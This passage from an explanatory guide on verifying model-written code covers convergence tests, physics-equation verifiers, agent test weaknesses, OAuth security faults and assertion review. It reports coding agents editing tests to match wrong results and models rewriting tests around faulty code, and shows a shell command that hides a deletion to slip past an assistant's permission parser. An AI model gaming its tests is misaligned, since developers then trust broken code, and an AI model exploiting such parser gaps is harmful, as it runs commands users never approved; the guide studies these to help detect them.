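as *Programming with Chebfun* (2026) defines it. If the error falls from 0.004 to 0.001, p = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2, so the method is second order. With a first-order method, halving the spacing only halves the error.

The table applies this to the rod with the heat source π² sin(πx). The correct program uses the standard second-order method, and the faulty one makes the source 1% too strong. The table lists the errors at the middle of the rod, where the exact temperature is 1.

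| Grid spacing | Error of the correct program | Error of the faulty program | Change in the faulty program's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.05303 | 0.06356 | |
| 1/8 | 0.01295 | 0.02308 | 0.04048 |
| 1/16 | 0.00322 | 0.01325 | 0.00983 |
| 1/32 | 0.00080 | 0.01081 | 0.00244 |

The correct program's error falls by a factor of about four each time, but the faulty program's error stops falling near 0.01, which nobody would notice on a graph of the temperature.

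A tester without a known solution would see only the last column, which compares each result with the one from the previous grid. Those differences also fall by a factor of about four, so the faulty program seems to work perfectly while it approaches the wrong answer. *FrFNO* (2026) warns that refining the grid shows only that a program converges to something, and combines this check with a manufactured solution and a comparison with an independently written solver.

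The developer also has to know which order to expect. The solver in *A high-performance elliptic solver for plasma boundary turbulence codes* (2025) is second order if the user fixes the value at the inner boundary, but first order if the user fixes the slope, because that part of the code uses a cruder approximation. In *Implicit-adjoint finite-volume topology optimization of two-dimensional conjugate heat transfer* (2026), one test gave an order of 2.00, and a test of heat carried along by a flow gave 0.81. Both results were fine, since the flow calculation uses a first-order method. A developer who expected 2 everywhere might spend days looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

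Textbooks list the order of accuracy of common methods, and a developer who knows which method the code uses can probably get it from a model too. Asking before running the test is safer, because a model given a result of 0.81 may justify that number even if it is wrong.

### Simulations that solve the wrong equation

A program can solve its equation accurately and still be useless because the equation is wrong. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, describe five such simulations of a substance spreading around a cavity. One lets the cavity wall absorb the substance, although the wall should be sealed. Another wrongly has the substance spread equally easily everywhere. All five run to completion and produce plausible pictures. Adding up the substance would reveal the absorbing wall, but not the wrong speed of spreading.

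Song and colleagues worked with MOOSE, a widely used simulation platform. A MOOSE user writes an input file listing the parts of the problem instead of programming the solver. Each part adds a known term to the equation or sets a condition at a boundary. For the rod, the file would list one part for −u″, one for the heat source and one for the temperature at each end.

Their verifier therefore reads the equation directly from the file:

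1. It looks up each object in a table that gives the corresponding mathematical term.
2. It collects the terms with their coefficients, boundary conditions and starting values, and puts them into a standard form, so that two halves of a term count the same as the whole.
3. It compares this list with the intended problem and marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. Objects missing from the table count as unresolved.

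The verifier doesn't run the simulation or ask a model for an opinion. To test it, Song and colleagues altered correct input files written by experts. They made 962 changes that kept the physics the same, such as renaming variables, and the verifier accepted all of them. Comparing the objects and parameters in the files instead would have raised 742 false alarms. They also made 1,313 changes to the physics, such as deleting a term or changing a coefficient, and the verifier accepted none of them. It flagged 1,286, left 9 unresolved, and couldn't reconstruct an equation for the other 18.

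They then gave 220 requests to each of three models. Among the files that ran, 41% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, 59% of GPT-5.4's and 60% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's had at least one confirmed violation, most often a wrong coefficient or boundary condition. In a similar test of newer models, the share was 68% for GPT-6 Sol and 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra. These models used little or no extended reasoning and wrote each file in one attempt, so a developer using a full coding agent may see fewer errors.

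Song and colleagues ran a sample of the files and found that 56 of 63 with violations gave results more than 1% off, compared with 6 of 48 that satisfied every check. In those 56 files, the error was typically about as large as the correct value.

All this depends on a correct statement of the intended problem, which the experts had supplied. A developer who doesn't know the physics might ask the model to write that statement. Song and colleagues tried this. They had each model turn the request into a list of terms and conditions, then used the verifier's report to repair the model's file. They compared the repaired files with files that the same model had checked by itself.

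For GPT-6 Sol and one smaller model, the report worked better than the self-check. For GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna, it worked worse and left the files less accurate than before the repair. In 28 of the 35 cases where the report made GPT-5.4 mini's file worse, the model had misread the request, the verifier correctly reported that the file disagreed with this reading, and the model changed correct code to match the misreading. Running the files wouldn't have revealed the problem, because for most of these models, more files ran after repairs based on the report than after self-checks.

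When Song and colleagues corrected the models' lists step by step, the report became more useful at each step and ended up better than the self-check for all three models. So a developer who can't write the list might do well to show the model's list to an expert. The expert can answer a question like "Is the cavity wall sealed?" in a few seconds without knowing MOOSE.

The verifier works because MOOSE files explicitly list the terms of their equations, which ordinary solver code often doesn't do. A language model can read such code instead, but *Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) found that a weaker model often recognised that a solver was invalid without finding what was wrong with it.

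### Why an agent's own tests were weak evidence

Coding agents usually test their programs before handing them over. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined how useful this testing is in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces. They gave 15 models 17 tasks with detailed specifications and ran each task five times. A program passed if it gave the same results as a reference program on inputs the model hadn't seen.

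Without being able to run anything, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 87.1% of its attempts to write code, the best result of the 15 models. But on average, only 49.9% of the tests it wrote accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty versions that Hamdi and colleagues had prepared. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best tests, at 82.6%, so the model that writes the best code isn't necessarily the best one to check it.

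Six of the models also worked as agents that could run and revise their code. They submitted 926 programs, of which 249 (27%) were wrong. Hamdi and colleagues had other models study the records of those attempts to find out why the agents' checks had missed the faults. More than one reason could apply to the same program.

| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
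| Missing cases | 73.1% | The agent tested only a neat cube, and the program failed on irregular shapes |
| Only general properties | 70.3% | The agent relied on a symmetry that correct programs have but wrong ones can have too |
| Same error in the test and the code | 28.5% | The agent misunderstood a material parameter and used it wrongly in both |
| Test changed to fit the result | 12.0% | The agent replaced a correct expected stress with the program's wrong one |
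| Code changed after the last test | 6.0% | The agent revised the calculation of permanent deformation, which then came out negative |
| Tolerance too wide | 4.4% | The test would have accepted a structure that didn't move at all |

The percentages are approximate because the models that assigned these reasons agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 cases, and another model decided the rest. A developer who doesn't know mechanics can still look for several of these weaknesses, for example by checking whether the agent tried more than one shape or by comparing the tolerance with the size of the expected result.

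The general properties in the table resemble the metamorphic relations and conserved quantities above. Checking them can prove a program wrong, but the agents treated a pass as proof that it was right. Comparing a program with a single known solution can mislead in the same way. One program by Fable matched an exact solution to within about 10⁻¹¹ and still had two faults.

GPT-6 Astra found those faults in another experiment, where one model wrote the program and a different one tested it. The tester had the specification but couldn't see the code or the coder's reasoning. Astra found that moving every point on an object's boundary by the same amount didn't move a point inside the object with them. The expected behavior is a metamorphic relation that anyone can understand, and the violation led Fable to find a wrong derivative in the code. With Astra as the coder and Fable as the tester,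 79 of 85 programs were correct, and with the roles reversed, 75 were. Hamdi and colleagues didn't test whether a single agent with the same budget would do as well, so part of the improvement may come from the extra work.

Other studies also suggest that tests are better if their author hasn't seen the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five models had written for ordinary programming tasks, leaving out those with obvious faults. Tests that a model wrote from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, while tests it wrote after the faulty code detected only about 14%. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't help.

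Tests based on faulty code can also make the fault harder to remove. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) inserted faults into past changes to three scientific and data-analysis libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. A model then wrote tests for the changed code and revised them until they passed, as many test generators do. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour, so fixing the fault would make them fail. Only 2.4% to 4.8% detected the fault.

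The method makes this outcome more likely, because a test fails when it detects the fault, and the model then tries to "fix" the test. Charoosaei and colleagues also used only faults that the library's existing tests had missed. Still, a developer can avoid much of this problem by having a model write the tests from the specification, in a separate conversation and before the code exists.

### What researchers do in practice

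In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) used a 2025 survey to analyse how researchers check generated code. The 527 respondents, most of them at American universities, each described one recent task and how they decided the result was acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues could classify 506 of the answers.

| Check the researcher mentioned | Share of answers |
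|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a graph | 16.2% |
| Used their knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used a set of automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |

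Many of these checks were probably sufficient. If a researcher asks for thicker lines on a graph, looking at the graph is enough. People may also check more than they report in a short answer. But few mentioned a check that used information from outside their exchange with the model, such as a known result or a colleague's opinion.

Researchers who had asked for mathematical or scientific code were more careful. They mentioned more than one check in 34 of 59 answers and relied solely on running the code in just 7. One researcher calculated a few electric currents by hand to see whether they balanced. This is a conservation check, because the current flowing into a junction must equal the current flowing out.

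Programming experience made little difference to how people checked. Those who used a given check had about as many years of experience as those who didn't, and the number of checks a person used was almost uncorrelated with experience (−0.03). The survey didn't measure how well people knew the subject of their code, so it can't show whether domain knowledge made a difference.

The longer people had programmed, the more they trusted themselves to do the task without AI, while their trust in the AI stayed about the same. Those with less than about four years of experience tended to trust the AI more than themselves, and those with more tended to trust themselves more. Experienced programmers were also somewhat more confident in their ability to judge the AI's output, but they didn't report checking it differently.

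This confidence in judging the output was almost uncorrelated with the number of checks people reported (0.05). It correlated more with their trust in the AI (0.33) and in themselves (0.30). A developer's feeling of having checked the code properly is therefore poor evidence that they have. Most of the researchers used ChatGPT rather than agents that run their own tests, so habits may have changed since.

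One researcher asked for a function with "heavy math that I didn't fully understand" and saw no need to understand it. They wrote a set of tests and confirmed that the function returned what they expected, but didn't mention where those expectations came from.

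## Finding security faults in code that works

Suppose the clinic in the billing example wants patients to see their bills online. Each bill has a web address that ends in the bill's number. The engineer logs in as a test patient, opens bill 1041 and sees the right amount. But a patient who changes 1041 to 1042 in the address bar may see somebody else's bill, including the treatments. A secure version of the program needs one more condition:

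```
def show_bill(user, number):       # any patient who has logged in
    return bills[number]

def show_bill(user, number):       # only the patient concerned
    if bills[number].patient != user:
        raise PermissionError
    return bills[number]
```

Patients who only open their own bills get the same result from both versions. The website never links them to anyone else's bill, so the clinic could use the insecure version for years without noticing the fault.

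A security requirement specifies what must not happen, even when someone is trying to make it happen. Passing tests of the intended use is weak evidence that code meets such a requirement, and so is passing a large number of random tests. The 3/n bound on the failure rate assumes that inputs arrive as they do in ordinary use, but an attacker chooses the input. If one input in ten billion triggers a flaw, users will probably never encounter it, but an attacker who knows that input can trigger the flaw every time.

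The engineer doesn't need an expert to see that the program should refuse in the case of bill 1042, since anyone can tell that, but the engineer may not think to try it.

### Cloudflare's OAuth library

OAuth is a standard that lets an app use someone's account with another service without learning the password. For example, a calendar app might use it to read a person's email. In its usual form, it works like this:

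1. The app sends the user's browser to the service's login server, with the app's ID and the address to return to.
2. The user logs in and approves the request.
3. The server sends the browser back to the return address with a temporary code.
4. The app exchanges the code for an access token, which gives it access to the account.

In early 2025, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare released a library for the server's side of this exchange. Claude wrote most of it. Cloudflare emphasised in the library's description that security experts had reviewed every line and compared it with the relevant standards. The library's author, Kenton Varda, needed a few days and estimated that writing it by hand would have taken weeks or months. In remarks quoted by Willison (2025), Varda called the library a nearly ideal task for a model because OAuth is well known and has a clear specification.

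The library had two faults despite the review. One concerned the return address. It arrives through the user's browser, so an attacker can replace it with their own and receive the code. To prevent this, apps register their addresses in advance, and the server must refuse any others. *RFC 9700*, the official recommendations for OAuth security, requires an exact match, with a small exception for apps running on the user's own computer.

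Cloudflare's library checked the address in step 4 but not when the request first arrived, and by step 4 the code had already gone to the attacker. According to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-4143* (2025), an attacker who lured a user to a malicious website could steal the user's credentials and impersonate them. The attack could work only if the user had approved the app before and the login server skipped the approval page for such users, as many servers do.

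The other fault concerned PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which makes a stolen code useless on its own. The app generates a random secret for each login and normally sends only a hash of it in step 1, a value computed from the secret that can't feasibly be reversed. In step 4, the app sends the secret itself, and the server checks that it matches the hash. Someone who has intercepted only the code can't supply the secret.

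MITRE's *CVE-2025-4144* (2025) reports that an attacker could make Cloudflare's library skip this check. The record classifies the fault as a downgrade attack, which generally means making a system fall back to a less secure method. With PKCE, an attacker might remove the hash from the request in step 1, leaving the server with nothing to compare the secret to. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore require the server to refuse a secret if the original request had no hash.

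Here is how a server with this weakness behaves:

| Hash in step 1 | Secret in step 4 | Secure server | Server open to a downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Correct | Accepts | Accepts |
| Present | Wrong | Refuses | Refuses |
| Missing | Any | Refuses | Accepts |

A legitimate app that uses PKCE always sends a hash and the correct secret. A careful tester would also try a wrong secret, and both servers pass that test too. To find the difference, the tester has to know about downgrade attacks or habitually leave out each part of a request in turn. Ordinary tests didn't reveal the missing address check because a legitimate app always uses a registered address.

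Cloudflare disclosed both faults on 30 April 2025 and fixed them in version 0.0.5. The official records list the method of discovery as unknown. The security company Miggo notes that the fix for the address check included a new test, which sends an invalid address and checks that the library rejects it. Someone who knew only that rule could have asked for this test before the release.

Judging how serious a fault is can take more knowledge than fixing it. Cloudflare rated the PKCE fault 5.3 out of 10 (medium), while GitLab's *CVE-2025-4144* (2025) rates it 9.8 (critical). They used different versions of the rating scale, but they also disagreed about what an attacker gains. GitLab assumed a severe loss of confidentiality and control. Cloudflare's rating seems more plausible, because PKCE is an additional layer of protection and bypassing it doesn't by itself give an attacker anyone's authorization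 code. A developer who knows none of this can still install the update, which was the only remedy according to OSV's *GHSA-qgp8-v765-qxx9* (2025).

### What the expert review caught and missed

Cloudflare's note in the official record describes the missing address check as a basic, well-known requirement. Varda knew about it and thought about it a lot while designing the library, but forgot to make sure that it was in the code.

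A missing security check is hard to notice when reading code, because every line present may be fine. The reviewer has to remember which checks should be there and look for them. A test can verify that a check is there every time it runs, even if no one remembers that the check is required.

The engineers did catch faults that a checklist might not have covered. The library encrypts some of the data it stores about users, so that someone who steals the database can't read it without a user's token. It doesn't store the tokens, only a hash of each as an ID. The project's published history, which includes the prompts, shows that Claude had locked the encryption key using the same hash that was stored beside it as the ID, so anyone with the database could have unlocked the data. An engineer noticed the problem and explained to Claude why the two values had to be different.

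At another point, Claude had stored a "backup" copy of an encryption key in the same record as the data, which defeated the purpose of encrypting the data. An engineer had Claude remove the copy. In both cases, the program could encrypt and decrypt data correctly. A test for these faults would have had to try to recover the data using only the contents of the database, as a thief would. Its author would have needed to understand the encryption well enough to know what a thief would try.

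The review also missed a slight bias in the random strings that the library used for tokens. This bias often arises when a program picks one of 62 letters and digits by dividing a random number from 0 to 255 by 62 and using the remainder. Since 256 = 4 × 62 + 8, eight of the characters come up 5 times in 256 and the rest only 4. The strings still look random, and the bias is too small to help an attacker guess a long token, but a reviewer who has seen the mistake before would recognise it at once.

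It isn't clear how thoroughly the engineers reviewed the code. On the first day, one developer added 21 changes directly to the main version with no visible review by anyone else, though the engineers may have reviewed them later. Ory's *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto* argues that fundamental design flaws remained even after experts had vetted the code. Ory sells login software, so it has an interest in discouraging people from building their own.

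Even so, a developer who knew nothing about OAuth could probably have found the missing address check by turning each "must" in the standard into a test, but probably would not have found the problem with the encryption key. How much expertise a security check requires therefore depends partly on whether someone has published the rule the code breaks.

### A security-critical parser that nobody reads

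Aaron Stannard relies almost entirely on tests. Stannard's *Software 2.0* describes ShellSyntaxTree, a parser for commands in bash and PowerShell, two languages for controlling a computer by typing. Netclaw, Stannard's AI assistant, uses the parser to decide which commands it may run without asking the user. If the user has approved `git pull`, which downloads changes to a project, Netclaw can run it again without asking. If the parser misreads a command, Netclaw may run something the user never approved.

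Thousands of Netclaw installations depend on the parser. Stannard rarely reads its code, and once left Codex working on it for about two and a half days. Stannard has written a parser by hand before but doesn't know either command language comprehensively and doesn't want to learn them.

Several safeguards reduce the risk of this approach. The parser only works out the structure of a command, not whether the command is safe. If a command is too complex to analyse, for instance because it depends on outside variables, the parser reports this instead of guessing. Stannard also collected thousands of commands that models had run through Netclaw, removed private details and turned the commands into tests. For PowerShell, Stannard had similar commands written to match the bash ones. All the tests run in under a minute after each change, and any new fault found in Netclaw becomes another test.

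Refusing to analyse difficult commands is probably the most valuable safeguard, since a refusal costs the user only an unnecessary question. But it helps only if the parser recognises that a command is difficult. Consider these:

```
git pull
git pull "$(rm notes.txt)"
```

Bash runs the command inside `$(...)` first, so the second line deletes a file. A parser that treated everything after `git pull` as ordinary text would let Netclaw run that line. Stannard's parser is supposed to flag such commands, but bash has many other ways to hide one command inside another.

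Stannard calls this approach verification rather than testing because it tries to be exhaustive. That term seems too strong. The commands come from normal use, so they are poor evidence of how the parser handles commands designed to deceive it. Stannard accepts that no collection can include every command, but an attacker needs only one missing command.

Faults also differ in how likely users are to report them. A user who has to approve `git pull` repeatedly will complain, but may never notice that Netclaw ran a command without asking. Stannard looks for both kinds of mistake, but real use will probably reveal far more of the harmless kind. To find more of the harmful kind, Stannard could generate deliberately awkward commands, run them in an isolated copy of bash, and compare the programs bash starts with those the parser reported. This is differential testing with bash as the reference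 program, and it wouldn't require Stannard to learn bash.

Stannard doesn't recommend the approach for most software and says developers should read most code written by models. Applications with user data, passwords and connections to other systems are much harder to verify with little effort.

### An experiment with 44 professional developers

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested how professional developers handle security code with and without a model. They used the website Freelancer to recruit 44 people with at least a year of Java experience. Each did two tasks, one with the assistant GitHub Copilot and one without any AI tool. Mousavi and colleagues varied the order of the tasks and which one came with Copilot, so 22 people did each task under each condition. All participants could search the internet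 and knew that their code would be judged on security.

In one task, participants had to set up an encrypted connection to a server. Everyone succeeded, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. The other task was to use Google's OAuth service to count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox. With Copilot, 20 of the 22 participants produced a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

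Two reviewers then examined the code by hand. None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

| Task | Fault | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Used an outdated encryption standard or didn't specify a version | 19 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Connection | Accepted every certificate | 2 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Connection | Didn't check the server's name | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
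| OAuth | Didn't use PKCE | All analysed programs | All analysed programs |
| OAuth | Didn't use the state parameter | All analysed programs | All analysed programs |

A certificate is a digital document that confirms a server's identity. If a program doesn't check the name on the certificate, an attacker can pose as the server with any valid certificate, even one issued to someone else. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal this fault, because the program still connects to the real server.

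The state parameter is a random value that an app sends with a login request and expects to get back. Without it or an equivalent protection, an attacker can trick someone's browser into completing a login that the attacker started. The victim may then save private data in the attacker's account. Willison (2024), in *GitHub OAuth for a static site using Cloudflare Workers*, describes a small program written by Claude that lacked this protection. The program worked, and Willison learned of the problem only when someone else pointed it out.

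Some of the faults behind "none fully secure" are less serious than the phrase suggests. Recent versions of Java disable the outdated encryption standards by default, so not specifying an encryption version is often harmless. Mousavi and colleagues also counted storing the OAuth app's secret unencrypted on the user's computer as a fault, but a desktop app can hardly hide a secret from the user. However, all 44 participants failed to check the server's name, which is a serious mistake.

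Participants who had more programming experience or had used the OAuth service before were significantly more likely to produce a working program. No participant produced a fully secure one, whatever their experience or familiarity with security, so the experiment can't show how much expertise would have been enough. Participants rated their own familiarity with the security protocols, so a high rating didn't necessarily mean they were specialists.

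Most participants didn't realise anything was wrong. After each task, they said whether they agreed that they had solved it securely, and they disagreed in only 11 of 88 answers. Only two participants deliberately raised security with Copilot, and both rated their familiarity with it highly. One asked for a security review of the OAuth code, received several recommendations, and finished without acting on them. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert, but the code in its first answer accepted every certificate. Copilot corrected this when the participant asked it to check again.

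Mousavi and colleagues later made a similar request in the 38 conversations they still had, asking Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices". Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 problems with encryption versions and 42% of the missing name checks. For the OAuth programs, it never mentioned PKCE or the state parameter. This version of Copilot used GPT-4o, an old model, and newer ones would probably do better.

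In an earlier study, from 2022, Perry and colleagues at Stanford gave security tasks to 47 students and professionals, some of whom used OpenAI's original Codex model. Those who used the model wrote less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security. Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on either the security of the code or participants' tendency to overestimate it. But Copilot doubled the number of OAuth programs that worked, and people are more likely to deploy an insecure program if it works.

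### Asking for security in the request

A developer can ask a model to write secure code. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) measured how much this helps. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, each built 100 web applications from a plain request, and again from the same request with an added paragraph on security. The paragraph included an instruction to follow the OWASP Top 10, a public list of common weaknesses in web applications, and named specific protections such as secure cookies and password hashing.

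Andročec ran the same set of automatic scanners on all 400 applications. Those built from the plain request averaged about 20 possible security problems, and those built with the extra paragraph averaged 13 to 14. After adjusting for differences such as task size, the reduction was 35%, with little difference between the two agents. Serious findings in the code the agents wrote fell from 103 to 54.

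The one-third drop in findings doesn't mean that risk fell by a third. Most of the improvement was in settings that scanners can easily detect, such as missing security headers (instructions that tell a browser how to treat a page), and Andročec didn't confirm that any of the findings were exploitable. A scanner can detect a missing header in any application, but it usually can't detect that bill 1042 belongs to another patient.

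As a side effect, the extra paragraph raised the average number of outside packages an application directly requested from about 3 to more than 6, and serious warnings about packages from 198 to 344. The agents often treated the listed protections as features to build. Among the Node.js applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 36 of 38 built with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 17 of 38 built without it.

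Of the 344 warnings, 220 appeared only with the extra paragraph, and they all came through three packages, including `bcrypt`, which hashes passwords. The warnings were about other software that these packages bring in to build themselves during installation, so a developer reading the application's code would see nothing wrong. Twelve applications used only alternatives that don't need such software, such as `bcryptjs`, and had no serious package warnings. The 67 that used at least one of the three averaged 5.1. Andročec didn't assign the packages at random, and twelve applications is a small sample, but it seems worth naming the packages in the request.

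Changes to existing software may be harder to secure this way. Andročec cites SusVibes, a test with 186 requests for new features in real projects. Only 11.8% of the strongest agent's solutions were secure, and hints about the possible weakness didn't solve the problem. An agent chooses the settings itself in a new application, but in an existing one the fault may depend on how the new code interacts with thousands of lines that other people wrote.

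### What a developer without security expertise can do

Using an established library with safe default settings removes many decisions that a developer could get wrong. The connection task shows how much defaults matter. Java checks by default whether a certificate comes from a trusted source, and 41 of the 44 participants ended up with that check. It doesn't check the server's name on this kind of connection unless the programmer requests it, and nobody did. The request takes three lines:

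```
SSLParameters p = socket.getSSLParameters();
p.setEndpointIdentificationAlgorithm("HTTPS");
socket.setSSLParameters(p);
```

A library for web requests normally does this automatically, so a developer who uses one doesn't need to know that the setting exists. A library can have faults of its own, as Cloudflare's did, but its maintainers can fix them for everyone who installs the updates.

Scanners also take little effort to use, and they are especially useful for finding packages with known faults, because someone else has already analyzed those packages. But they produce false alarms, and Andročec set aside 832 of 7,553 findings as probably false. A clean scan is also weak evidence that a program is secure, because scanners can miss an entire kind of fault. Mousavi and colleagues tried a respected scanner for misuse of security functions, but it didn't reliably detect the connection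 faults they were studying, and they knew of no automatic tool for the OAuth faults.

To find faults that depend on what the program is for, a developer can ask a model to list who might attack it, what they would want and what they could try. Lodderstedt and colleagues give such a list for OAuth. It includes attackers who can lure a user to any web address, attackers who control the network, and attackers who can read the server's answer but not change it. The developer can then request a test for each threat that carries out the attack and expects it to fail. For the clinic's website, the list might begin like this:

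| Threat | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A patient reads someone else's bill | Log in as one patient and open another's bill | The program refuses |
| A stranger reads a bill | Open its address without logging in | The login page appears |
| A patient lowers a bill | Log in as a patient and send the request that a clerk's page uses to change an amount | The program refuses |
| A patient runs a script in a clerk's browser | Enter a name containing `<script>` and open the clerk's page | The name appears as plain text |
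| A stranger guesses a password | Enter a thousand wrong passwords | The program blocks or slows further attempts |

The engineer can judge every result in the last column without being a security expert. To check that the tests work, the engineer can temporarily remove each protection and see whether the corresponding test fails, as in mutation testing.

The model may leave out a threat, just as Copilot never mentioned the state parameter. It is safer to give the model a published list, such as RFC 9700 for OAuth or the OWASP Top 10 for web applications, and ask for a test of every requirement that applies. This works less well for a design that no list covers. If the clinic wanted its own scheme for encrypting patient records, the engineer could test that the right password opens a record and a wrong one doesn't, but a scheme that stored the key next to the record could pass both tests.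 Ruling out such faults may take a specialist or, for some properties, a machine-checked proof. The clinic can avoid most of the problem by using an established encryption library and following its instructions for storing keys.

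## Reading the code, its tests and its explanations

Cloudflare's engineers found the badly protected encryption key by reading code that already encrypted and decrypted data correctly. Reading can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, but only if the reader recognises it. The engineer in the billing example can read `sum((m + 7) // 15 for m in minutes)` many times and find nothing wrong, because the line does what it appears to do.

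Models also write tests, explanations and assertions (checks in the code that raise an error when a condition is false). These are usually shorter than the program, so some researchers have proposed that developers review them instead. That helps only if people can tell a correct assertion from an incorrect one.

### Judging assertions written by a model

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description of its purpose and one assertion about its result, and had to say whether the assertion was correct. They could assume that the functions were correct. Older OpenAI models had written the assertions, one correct and one incorrect for each function.

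One function, `has_close_elements`, takes a list of numbers and a threshold. It returns True if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. Here is a slightly rewritten version of an assertion about its result, `ret`:

```
assert not ret or any(a != b and abs(a - b) < threshold
                      for a in numbers for b in numbers)
```

In words, either the function returned False, or the list contains two different numbers that are closer together than the threshold. This has two errors, although it sounds right.

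- If the function returns False, `not ret` is true and the assertion passes whatever the numbers are. A function that always returned False would therefore pass for every list.
- The condition `a != b` should stop the assertion from comparing a number with itself, but it compares values instead of positions. For the list [3, 3] and a threshold of 0.5, the function correctly returns True, since the two numbers are 0 apart. The assertion skips this pair because 3 equals 3, finds no other pair, and raises an error on a correct result.

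A better assertion compares positions and requires True exactly when a close pair exists:

```
n = len(numbers)
assert ret == any(abs(numbers[i] - numbers[j]) < threshold
                  for i in range(n) for j in range(i))
```

Only 17.6% of the participants who judged an incorrect assertion for this function recognised that it was incorrect. Across all the functions, participants correctly judged about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, the latter being about the rate expected from guessing. Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they judged it correctly.

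Suppose a model writes 100 assertions and 10 of them are wrong. A reader with these success rates would accept about 5 of the wrong ones and reject 23 or 24 of the correct ones. About 7% of the accepted assertions would still be wrong, compared with 10% before the review. The true figure may differ, since people might read differently when fewer of the assertions are wrong.

Most of the assertions came with a comment explaining them in English. Comments didn't improve accuracy overall, even when they described the assertion exactly. When a comment left out part of what the assertion checked, participants were less accurate than with an exact comment, and more confident than with no comment. For example, one comment said that a function's result must be sorted and contain only elements found in both of two lists, but didn't mention that the assertion also ruled out duplicates. Someone who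 reads that comment first may not look for the missing condition.

Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python, practice with assertions or use of language models made people more accurate, though a sample of 86 could miss a small effect. The functions required no specialist knowledge, so the experiment didn't test whether a physicist would do better with assertions about physics.

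Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. Many compared the description with the assertion part by part. This works well when the assertion is missing a part, such as a requirement that all the inputs be whole numbers. It is less useful for `a != b`, because the assertion has a part that seems to match "two numbers". Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 answers, and 7 of those were wrong.

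A developer can check an assertion by running it instead of only reading it. Trying the list [3, 3] would reveal one of the errors in `has_close_elements`, and replacing the function with one that always returns False would reveal the other. The developer doesn't need to understand the notation to run either test.

### Business users and data analyses

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals, who knew the subject but not the programming, to find flaws in eight analyses of a fictional TV company's sales. The model Llama 3.1 had written and run the code, and the participants read a plain-English account of the methods and results.

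Virk and Liu gave participants good reason to be suspicious. Every task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best participants received a $6 bonus on top of the basic $8. Participants also had to restate the model's method in their own words before criticising it.

| What the model had to do | Flaw in its analysis | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate sales at the best price between $800 and $1,200 | It tried only $1,000 | 5 of 10 |
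| Explain sudden peaks in sales | It ignored holidays | A minority |
| Find the marketing choices that maximise sales | It never considered going beyond past levels, for example by spending more on advertising than ever before | Nobody |
| Add factors that help to predict sales | It left out factors it should have included | Nobody |

Recognizing that holidays affect sales takes basic marketing knowledge, and noticing that the model tried only one price takes no special knowledge. The participants tended to discuss the methods in general terms and were better at spotting errors in the text than omissions. Some objections were mistaken. One participant, for example, wanted to use more data for testing the model than for training it.

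Several people asked for graphs and concrete results. In one analysis, the model reported a mean squared error of about 133,936,095, which means little to most people. Its square root, about 11,600, is in the same unit as sales, so someone who knows the company's typical weekly sales could judge whether an error of that size matters.

In a second survey, 18 other people read accounts that set out the model's method in numbered steps. Half of the accounts also listed alternatives to each step. Eight of 9 participants noticed that the model had tried only one price when they read the steps alone, compared with 4 of 9 when the account included alternatives. The alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks, though with groups this small the differences may be due to chance.

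These results are consistent with the example of the clerk who sees a "2" next to sixteen minutes and objects. The clerk judges a concrete result of a familiar kind, whereas the business users had to apply what they knew to an unfamiliar method. Domain experts will probably help a developer more by judging particular outputs than by approving a description of the program.

### Whether evidence can replace reading

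The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that programmers need to understand a system better when they work with AI than when they work without it. Someone who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change probably won't work. If a model writes the change and the automatic tests pass, the reviewer can approve it without discovering that they don't understand the code.

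The reviewer therefore has to judge their own understanding, and Spinellis cites psychological research suggesting that people do this badly. People who know little about a subject tend to overrate their ability, and many think they can explain how a can opener or a sewing machine works until they have to. Models make the problem worse by writing faulty code that looks plausible. People also tend to trust automated suggestions too much.

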